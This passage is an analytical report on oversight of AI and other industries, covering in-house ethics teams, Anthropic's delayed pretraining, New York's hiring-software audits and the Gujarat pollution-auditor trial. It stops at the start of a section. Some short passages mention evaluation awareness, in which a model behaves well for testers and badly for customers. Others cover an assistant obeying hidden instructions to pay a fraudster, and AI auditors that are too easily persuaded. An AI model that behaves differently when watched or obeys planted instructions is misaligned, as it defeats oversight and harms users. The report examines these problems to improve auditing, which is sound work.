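When a company announces that it has an AI ethics team, outsiders usually don't learn how many people work in it, which products they review or how often managers overrule them. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team shrank from about 30 people to seven but kept its name, so anyone who knew only the name would have had no reason to trust the team less.

Suppose a company releases 400 AI features a year and has seven ethics specialists, each of whom has time to review eight features properly. Together they cover 56 features, or 14%. Suppose they expose 32% of the serious faults in those features, like the strong embedded team in the earlier example, and managers fix half of the faults they hear about. The share of all serious faults that the team removes is

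0.14 × 0.32 × 0.5 ≈ 2.2%

If 20% of the features had a serious fault to begin with, 19.6% still have one at release. A customer may assume that the team examines every feature, finds 80% of the serious faults and gets all of those fixed, and so put the risk at 4%. The gap between 4% and 19.6% is false assurance, and it can arise even if all seven specialists are excellent at their jobs and the company never lies.

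The team is still useful because it removes nearly two of the 80 serious faults each year, which could easily be worth seven salaries. It becomes harmful only if people rely on it too much. Customers may share information they would otherwise have kept private, and lawmakers may decide that the company needs no outside check. Product teams may also take less care because they think ethics is someone else's responsibility, an attitude some people described to Ali and colleagues.

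Companies could prevent much of this by publishing the number of full-time specialists, the share of releases they reviewed, and how many of their recommendations managers accepted, rejected or postponed. These details matter because Microsoft's May 2023 figure of "nearly 350 people" gives a very different impression from its figure of 129 people working full time. An outside auditor could check such figures quickly, but the figures would still need some interpretation, because a team can raise its acceptance rate by recommending only what managers already want.

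### Products that in-house teams changed

There are also documented successes. In June 2022, when Microsoft published new rules for responsible AI, it announced that it would withdraw face-analysis features that it sold as able to infer people's emotions or identify attributes such as age and gender. No court had ordered it to do so. Microsoft said experts inside and outside the company had pointed out that scientists do not agree on what an emotion is, and that it is hard to generalise from facial expressions.

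Microsoft described another case at the same time. In 2020 an academic study found that speech recognition programs from several companies made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft concluded that its pre-release tests had covered too few varieties of speech, and brought in an expert on language and society to help it collect better data. Outsiders found the fault, and people inside the company had to fix it. The email assistant could easily have the same fault with second-language writers, and its maker might first learn of it from an outside study.

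Some of the companies in *Minimum Viable Ethics* required ethics reviews for product releases. Reviewers there could require essential changes before launch and let less urgent ones wait. In another case, ethics staff wanted to restrict sensitive uses of a new generative AI product. The product team refused to limit a feature it was keen to sell, but accepted more cautious limits on other parts of the system. This partial success probably made the product safer than it would have been without the ethics staff.

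These examples probably understate what in-house teams achieve, because dismissals and closures make news and prevented harms rarely do. If a specialist persuades colleagues in the first month not to let the email assistant keep copies of customers' messages, no fault appears and nobody writes about it. But for the same reason, a useless team can claim that it prevented many harms, and outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise.

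### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is the clearest recent example of a developer holding itself back. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Anthropic had decided that the model needed better alignment and security than it could then provide, so it wanted time to improve how reliably the model does what its developers intend and to protect its weights, the files anyone would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

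Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Whether a company loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can examine the model's internals, and whether it is willing or obliged to hold the model back when something looks wrong. If he is right, people inside the company are in the best position to reduce the risk.

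A six-week delay is expensive for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind. Anthropic accepted that commercial cost without waiting for an accident, whereas Amazon's executives abandoned clearer pages once subscriptions fell. Anthropic's decision is good evidence that a developer can slow down voluntarily.

The delay is weaker evidence that in-house safety teams have the power to make a developer slow down. Amodei writes that "we" decided, and his statement doesn't name a team that asked for the delay. METR's evaluators were already working inside Anthropic by then, so the company's own staff may not deserve all the credit. The chief executive can also end the delay at any time. In January, outsiders will need evidence from someone other than Anthropic to be confident that the company has met its higher standard and not merely reached the end of the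 six weeks.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project call the essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei a step in the right direction, but not far enough. They think making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they believe it would probably also take an international agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. An outside auditor at Anthropic could not overcome these objections either, because they concern how much any single company can achieve.

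### Seeing a model while it learns

Another argument for in-house safety teams is that only they can watch a model during training. Developers can test a model repeatedly as it learns, so they can see when a bad behaviour first appears, which rewards encouraged it and whether changing the training removes it. They can also stop training the same afternoon. An outsider who receives the finished model two weeks before launch cannot observe how its behaviour developed.

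The finished model may also recognise when it is being tested, and could then behave well for the tester and badly for customers. Records from earlier in training could therefore be very valuable. Korbak and colleagues describe Balesni as one of the first people to notice AI systems becoming aware that they were being evaluated.

Korbak's work at OpenAI shows what insiders can do. When the reasoning of the company's Astra models became harder to monitor, he worked to find the cause. An outsider could perhaps have noticed the decline by comparing the finished models, but would probably have needed to know how OpenAI trained them to find the cause, and companies guard those details closely.

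Employees usually know far more about training than outsiders do because companies give employees access and refuse it to others. A company could let an embedded evaluator see the same records on the same day, and Amodei has asked all frontier developers to do so. Employees would still have some advantage, since people who built a system remember why they made each decision and know whom to ask. They also have the authority to change the training, which evaluators lack.

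### Embedded ethics

In 2020, a group of academics including McLennan and Fiske proposed embedded ethics, a more systematic version of in-house advice, for AI in medicine. An ethicist joins a project while the engineers are still planning it, attends their regular meetings and stays until the end. They look for problems, discuss them with the engineers and help design solutions.

An ethicist on the email assistant team might first ask whose messages the team will use to test it. In the second month, she might interview second-language writers and learn that many of them copy phrases from old emails, which the assistant mistakes for spam. She could then work with an engineer on a better filter and test it with the same writers before launch. An auditor brought in later would have to discover the problem from the assistant's mistakes.

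The approach differs from what Montgomery described at Microsoft because its supporters developed it largely in university research, where the ethicist's salary does not depend on a product manager and the project may have no sales target. If a company copies the meetings but makes the ethicist report to the person responsible for the launch, the ethicist keeps the access but loses much of the independence. The company could preserve more of both by paying embedded ethicists from a central budget and letting a head of ethics decide their promotions, as Microsoft does with its deputy security chiefs.

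Evidence of results is scarce. The people who run these projects mostly report their own experience, and they tend to believe in the method. A scientist interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* said their company had tried deep embedded work on its last few projects, but the ethics staff had joined each one at a different stage, with different access and resources. Those differences would make it hard to draw general conclusions.

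Companies could collect better evidence cheaply by having each embedded ethicist log every recommendation, its date and what the team did about it. An outside tester could later check whether the changes had worked. If teams adopted 70% of the advice they received in the first month and 20% of what they received in the last, that would support the case for early involvement. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because ethicists may save their most expensive requests until they have seen the finished product.

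## New York City's required audits of hiring software

Ethics staff inside companies usually have to persuade a manager before anything changes. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144 has, since July 2023, required employers to get an independent audit for race and sex bias before they use certain automated hiring tools, and to publish a summary of the results. It was the first law to require such audits of commercial software. Few employers have published a summary, and the reasons matter to anyone who wants similar rules for AI companies.

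### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion, but only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

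Two shops could use the same program to score applicants, and only one might need an audit. A shop that gives the score half the weight and splits the rest between an interview and references needs one, while a shop that weights all three equally does not, although an applicant can't tell the difference.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it also must not have an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor, or a significant financial interest in either. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, just as a shop chooses its card security assessor.

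The employer must post the audit's date, a summary of its results and the source of the data it used in the jobs section of the employer's website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool, at least ten business days before using it on them, but it need not offer them another way to apply. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. A year of daily violations at the top rate would cost about $547,500.

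### The impact ratio

The audit's central calculation is simple. Suppose 100 men and 50 women apply for a job, and the tool sends 40 of the men and 15 of the women forward to an interview. The selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women. The impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's:

0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US federal hiring guidelines, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This tool's ratio is just below that, but it would have been exactly 0.8 if the tool had chosen one more woman, so a result based on so few people deserves caution.

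The auditor makes the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women, comparing each group with the one that did best. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 if the employer publishes the figure. But other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant could use that figure as evidence in a lawsuit. An employer with a bad result may therefore face more legal risk if it publishes the result than if it ignores Local Law 144.

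### Can a number measure fairness?

The city's rule illustrates the calculation with an invented example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The tool scores 64.2% of Hispanic applicants above the median but only 37.5% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.58. The required calculation does not test whether a high score for culture fit predicts good work. A program that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.0 in a large sample, but would be useless to the employer and unfair to every good candidate it rejected.

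A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination either. If a job requires a nursing licence and a smaller share of male applicants than female applicants have one, a tool that correctly screens for the licence will select men at a lower rate.

An impact ratio based on the median score can also miss a serious difference. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, 15 men and 5 women, the ratio at that cut-off is 5% ÷ 15%, or 0.33. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the use of the median because employers set their own thresholds.

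The required audit also leaves out disability, age and pregnancy. A tool that scores recorded interviews could mark down everyone who stammers and still have a perfect ratio between men and women. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often means Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Small groups do produce unreliable ratios. In the culture fit example, three of four Pacific Islander men score above the median and two of four women do. That one-person difference gives the men a ratio of 1.00 and the women a ratio of 0.67.

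A number can still be useful as a warning, because it is easy to calculate and a very low ratio gives someone a reason to investigate. Numbers are more useful where each case has a right answer. For the email assistant, an auditor could compare how often it misreads messages from first-language and second-language writers, because a person can check what each message meant. Errors in hiring are harder to measure, because an employer seldom learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

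A specialist on the hiring team could ask whether culture fit is worth measuring at all. An outside auditor could also ask, but Local Law 144 doesn't require the client to pay the auditor to investigate that question.

### 18 audit reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes how, in the autumn of 2023, researchers had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as a job seeker might. Each student had up to 30 minutes to search an employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited employers to correct mistakes.

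| Employers | Number checked | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents, but the other 380 didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have sent their notices by email, which the law allows. Many may have decided that the law didn't cover their tools. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

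Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such hiring software for jobs in New York City but still used it elsewhere. The group is small and self-selected, and employers that were breaking the law had little reason to reply.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed a report with low ratios from its website before the students began searching. It may have done so because it had stopped using the tool, but it didn't reply when the researchers asked.

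### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports by 11 auditors. These covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications. Much of that software may be outside the law's scope, so the gap suggests that some companies may be breaking the law but doesn't show how many.

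In this larger collection, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. That seems to contradict the nine low ratios in 386, but a full audit contains up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they occur independently, the chance that an audit contains at least one is

1 − 0.977^23 ≈ 41%

So most of the apparent contradiction comes from counting audits instead of ratios. For the same reason, one low ratio in a long table is weak evidence of a biased tool.

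Missing information is a worse problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and in several audits most had not. Suppose 20 more people had applied in the first example without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 15 of 70 women, and the ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.54. If the tool had selected all 20, the ratio would rise to 1.25. Gerchick and colleagues did similar calculations for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, though they recognise that such extreme cases are unlikely. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data were distributed like the others.

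Some audits provided almost no information about the tool. The rules allow invented "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so the audit did not test the hiring software.

Other audits combined real data from several employers, which the rules also allow. Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools made by HireVue. Combining data gives an auditor larger groups to compare, but readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they are reading. If one employer interviews the top half of applicants and another the top tenth, the combined results may not describe either employer.

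### The city found one problem and the state found 17

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The fullest description of the review is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI, a consulting firm that performs these bias audits and may gain business from stricter enforcement.

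The city examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies posted the results. The city had access to technical experts in another department but seldom consulted them.

The comparison is good evidence that the city checked poorly, but it includes only employers that had made some effort to comply, so it can't show how many others used a covered tool and published nothing. The 17 are also only potential violations, and the city declined to investigate all of them fully.

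The city mostly waited for complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint phone line, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of their calls never reached the right department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Even a good phone line would have had limited value, because applicants can't see how much weight an employer gives to a score.

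The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, the change most likely to reach employers that publish nothing.

The law was still in force in August 2026, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Enforcement may now improve because the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has more money and staff and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Some other governments have not copied the audit requirement. Connecticut's 2026 law, for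 example, relies on notices to applicants instead.

### What auditors told interviewers

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other people involved in the audits between July 2023 and January 2024. Some auditors refused to take part, so the interviews may not be typical.

Auditors commonly had trouble getting data. The law requires the employer to get an audit, but the vendor that built the tool often has the data and is not required to share it. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party". Others said confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers had kept them from getting data they needed. A specialist embedded at the employer would have the same trouble, because the tool belongs to another company.

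Some clients had no record of applicants' sex or race and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. One had no data on sex and assumed an even split between men and women because that is roughly the split in the population. Auditors also described colleagues guessing race and sex from applicants' names, although the city forbids it.

Clients could also put pressure on auditors over the results. One auditor compared giving a client bad news to the stages of grief, starting with the client insisting that it must have sent the wrong data. The same auditor said the rules gave so little guidance on selecting data that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewees said they would never do this, but a reader of a published audit couldn't tell if somebody had. Cen and Alur (2024) similarly observe in *From Transparency to Accountability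 and Back* that the rules leave auditors to decide how to examine the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The auditors disagreed about what independence means. Many audited companies they already knew, and some also sold advice to their audit clients. Two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Employers' own staff did some of the early audits, on the theory that a different department counted as independent. This amounts to using a central in-house team, which seems to conflict with the city's ban on auditors who work for the employer.

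### Why the results were weak

The results may be this weak because the law lets too many employers decide that it doesn't cover them, because the city hasn't enforced it strictly enough, or because outside audits are a poor way to find bias.

The narrow definition probably explains much of the shortage of published audits. Twenty-three employers said the law did not apply to them, which fits this explanation, and several auditors called the law's scope too open to interpretation. Groves and colleagues also read 46 public comments on the draft rules, in which campaigners asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist". They argued that employers would use the words to escape the law. Industry groups wanted to keep them, and the city did. One hiring platform proposed replacing the independent auditor with an internal team.

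Weak enforcement better explains why poor audits stayed online, and it also meant that employers' claims of exemption went untested. If an employer with a bad audit thinks there is a 1% chance that the city will fine it for a full year at the top rate, its expected fine is 1% of $547,500, or $5,475. A single discrimination lawsuit could easily cost more, so its lawyers may sensibly advise it to publish nothing.

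It is hard to say which of these two failures did more damage, because the definition makes the law hard to enforce, and employers can abuse the definition more easily when enforcement is weak. The city could find out by asking 100 large employers to list their hiring tools and explain how they weigh the results, then inspecting a random sample. If most of the exemptions were genuine, the definition would be the main problem. If many were false, better enforcement could achieve a lot without a new law.

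The evidence against outside auditing itself is weaker. More than half the audits Gerchick and colleagues found included an unflattering ratio, so some auditors do report bad numbers about paying clients, and some clients publish those numbers. In-house staff would also struggle with missing data and uncooperative vendors. Other faults came from the city's design of the audits, which gave auditors no right to the vendor's data and let employers choose their auditors.

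But even with better enforcement, an honest outside auditor who only compares selection rates will miss a worthless test. Anyone with the data and a spreadsheet can calculate an impact ratio, so an outsider mainly adds independence. Someone also has to examine what the tool measures, and an auditor will do that only if the law or the client requires it.

### A first group of AI auditors

Defenders of the law reply that a first attempt should not have to be perfect. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed compared it to the first pancake, which usually comes out badly but makes the later ones better. Before 2023 no law had created regular work for AI auditors. By late 2024 at least 11 firms had published audits under Local Law 144 and had learned about problems with vendors and missing data that few people had faced before.

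Some vendors also had their tools audited, though the law did not require it. Of 19 audit reports that researchers found soon after the law took effect, five came from vendors. A vendor may do this to win customers, but finding a fault in a widely used tool could help applicants at hundreds of employers. The law may also have strengthened some in-house work. One auditor said the work had led clients to write down how their AI systems operated, so other staff could question them.

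In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to run the tests the law requires. Cheaper tests could make audits practical for small employers, but they could also encourage employers to buy only the required table of numbers. Two of the interviewees said that advising companies on AI paid better than the yearly audit, so auditors may depend on selling help to the companies they are supposed to judge.

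These benefits are real, but they don't show that hiring became fairer. Repeated audits of the same tools could provide some evidence by showing whether low ratios rose from one year to the next. But Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones.

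## An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Employers in New York choose and pay the auditors who check their hiring software, and merchants do the same with card-security assessors. This may make auditors lenient, but it is hard to measure how much, because someone has to know what an honest auditor would have reported. With pollution, a second team can measure the same chimney again. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial that used this method at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

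### Readings just below the limit

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The court did try to limit conflicts of interest. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed a new certificate every two years, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and did little with them.

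The figures for suspended particulate matter, the dust and droplets in smoke, were especially suspicious. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When independent teams repeated the measurements, they found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that range. A reading just below the limit is convenient to invent because it is legal but not suspiciously low.

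Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to hide bad results would have had no reason to make a clean plant look worse, so many of these auditors had probably not taken any measurements. Their detection rate was therefore low, as well as their reporting rate.

### Four changes to the system

The 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat were mostly textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

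Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. A plant could no longer look for a lenient auditor or replace one who had given it a bad report.

Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever they reported, from a central pool that the researchers had raised for the trial. The fee was enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit.

Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The colleges could not audit this class of plant themselves, so they had no clients to win by being lenient. Auditors knew the 20% rate but not which readings the colleges would repeat. An auditor who invented ten readings had about an 11% chance (0.8<sup>10</sup>) that none would be checked.

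In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the colleges' results received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

### More honest reports and less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges measured pollution at a sample of plants in both groups. The results for all pollutants together were:

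| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings really over the limit | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings that auditors reported as over the limit | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Chance that a "clean" reading was really over the limit | 34% | 8% |

The last row can be calculated from the others, assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty. Under the old system, auditors reported 84.5% of readings as clean, including the 28.8% that were actually violations, so 34% of clean reports were false (28.8 ÷ 84.5). A regulator who knew nothing about a plant would have put the chance of a violation at 44%, so a clean report was of little use until the new system made it much more reliable.

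The new system didn't end false reporting. Auditors working under it still put 39% of plants in the suspicious band for smoke, compared with 14% based on the colleges' measurements.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never submitted a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%.

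Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of the difference. When the researchers cap the top 1% of readings, the effect falls to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine, since those plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

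### Which change mattered most?

The researchers chose at random which plants entered the new system, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways, and the new system is the best explanation for the difference between them. But each plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the trial can't show how much any one change contributed. To measure that, the researchers would have needed separate groups, such as one where auditors were randomly assigned but nothing else changed, and they judged 473 plants too few.

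The changes also depend on each other. If the fee had risen without repeat checks, auditors could have kept the extra money without doing better audits. If the colleges had checked readings while plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still have won clients. The move to pooled payment itself combined two changes, because it also nearly doubled the usual fee.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that a report was 18 percentage points less likely to show a plant within the limit if the plant was in the new system. The firms' honesty therefore depended on who had hired them and who might check their work, which rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

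The evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped is weaker. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations in the new system at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, but not in the other group. However, the researchers did not randomise the bonuses, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

Gujarat adopted a version of the package in January 2015. IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* describes random assignment, random checks, and fees that come from a central pool "and/or" follow a fixed scale. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors and plants pay a fixed cost. This leaves no fee to negotiate, but it isn't exactly the system the trial tested. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that India's national rules also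 assign auditors at random. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that these rules still need pooled fees and repeat audits.

### Why more inspections did little

The same economists ran another trial in Gujarat at the same time. The regulator roughly doubled how often its own inspectors visited a randomly chosen group of plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that these plants complied only slightly more often.

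Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the same economists, explains why. Plants already had working equipment, and the regulator could punish them harshly, even by shutting them down. But it punished only the worst polluters, most of which it was already visiting. An average plant could expect no penalty even if an inspector came every day.

The regulator's records from the audit trial show that it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant's pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. That probably explains why better audits reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, and why the share of readings within the limit barely rose. If the regulator had never punished anyone, the new system might have produced honest reports without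 reducing pollution.

An AI audit also needs someone who will act on it, which Amazon's staff lacked when they warned about the Prime pages.

The inspection trial is also a reason not to choose everything at random. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections directed by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because the regulator has some idea where the worst plants are. An AI regulator could therefore pick auditors at random but direct them to the models and risks that worry it most.

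### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks and companies that issued debt commonly chose and paid the agency that rated it. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of what followed.

Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments made by bundling many debts together. One team at the agency produced ratings for clients, and an internal surveillance team monitored those ratings. The surveillance team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted which ratings the agency later lowered. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

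Both studies' results are consistent with the Gujarat trial, though neither was an experiment, and a later downgrade tests honesty much less directly than a second measurement does. Griffin and Tang's result is also mildly encouraging for in-house teams, because the more accurate people had the same employer as the less accurate ones but didn't have to please the client.

### Repeating a test on an AI model

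Some AI tests can be repeated, much like a smoke reading. Suppose an evaluator sends the email assistant 100 messages with hidden instructions to pay a fraudster, and it obeys ten of them. A second team could run the same test on the same version of the assistant. AI models don't always respond the same way, so the second team might easily count 14 payments, but a count of 40 would need an explanation.

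A judgement about whether a model is safe enough to release is much harder to check. Two honest evaluators could disagree about the same evidence, so disagreement would not show that either had been lenient. A second team could still check the facts behind the judgement, such as whether the tests took place and whether the report left out any bad results. That would at least expose an auditor who reported tests nobody had run, as many auditors in Gujarat apparently did.

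Of the Gujarat reforms, paying auditors for accuracy transfers worst to AI work. When nobody knows the right answer, a bonus can only reward agreement with the second team. An evaluator who suspected a rare danger but expected the second team to miss it would then earn more by not reporting it.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes a different way to make mistakes expensive. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and the insurers would assess the risk or hire specialists to do it. An insurer that was too lenient would pay more in claims. This could work well for an AI assistant that sometimes pays fraudsters. But extreme disasters are the hardest risks to judge, and Weil accepts that insurance would work badly for them, because the losses would exceed anything an insurer could pay, leaving it with no more at stake than a paid auditor.

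Using AI models as the second team would be cheap, but an auditor built on the same model as the system it checks is likely to have the same blind spots, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns. AI auditors can also be too easy to persuade. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a small experiment in which one AI system defended a decision on incomplete evidence and another audited it. In 25 cases where the defender couldn't reply to the auditor's doubts, the auditor never wrongly approved the decision. When the defender could reply, the auditor approved the decision without any new evidence in about 12% of cases. Reminding the auditor to stay independent cut this to 4%. A second team, human or AI, should probably record its own results before it hears the company's explanation.

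### Few developers and few evaluators

In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the sample. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, and few outside bodies can test their models thoroughly. If three evaluators qualify to examine a developer, but one employs several of its former staff and another sells it advice, only one independent evaluator is left and random selection is impossible.

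Even a random draw from a small pool of evaluators would stop a developer from dropping one because of last year's report. The draw might need to happen less often than in Gujarat, since an evaluator can take months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex work such as financial audits.

Repeat checks would also need a different design. If a second team checked a random 20% of reports, an evaluator that wrote two a year would have a 64% chance of going unchecked that year. Repeating a random 20% of the tests in every report would be better.

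Pooled payment carries over to AI best, because it doesn't depend on many companies or repeatable measurements. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. It suggests 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate after a set period.

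This would remove the assessor's fear of losing a client, but, as Koivula and Tlaie recognise, the assessor could still hope for a job with the client or own shares in it. Unlike the Gujarat pool, a voluntary fund could also lose contributors over a harsh report. If one of five left, the fund might lose a fifth of its income, and everyone working for it would know that. The contributions should therefore be compulsory, or at least paid several years ahead.

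Several other works propose parts of the package. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites the Gujarat trial as evidence that how AI auditors are chosen and paid affects their work. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests giving early access to auditors the developer did not select. *Who Audits Whom* gives its highest grade for independence to auditors who are appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and who have enforceable access rights.

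Brundage and colleagues ask for less. They say that payment should not depend on the results, and that publishing the terms may help when the client pays. But a client that must pay the same fee whatever the auditor finds can still hire somebody else next year, so these measures would leave much of the Gujarat problem unsolved.

Existing law often lets companies choose their own auditors. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms appoint their own, subject to rules on independence. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) asks whether a big accounting firm would hesitate to publish a negative report on a platform whose accounts it also audits. Weil finds the same conflict of interest in American proposals of 2026.

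With so few developers, a government could also assess them itself. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. But Gujarat's court brought in private auditors because the government's own inspections seemed to have failed.

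## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

Gujarat's pollution auditors visited each plant three times a year, but in October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR a place to work, company equipment and access to its internal systems, while METR remained their employer. This is the clearest attempt so far to combine an employee's knowledge with an outsider's independence. Two reports METR published on 5 November give an early idea of how well it works.

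### Amodei's proposal

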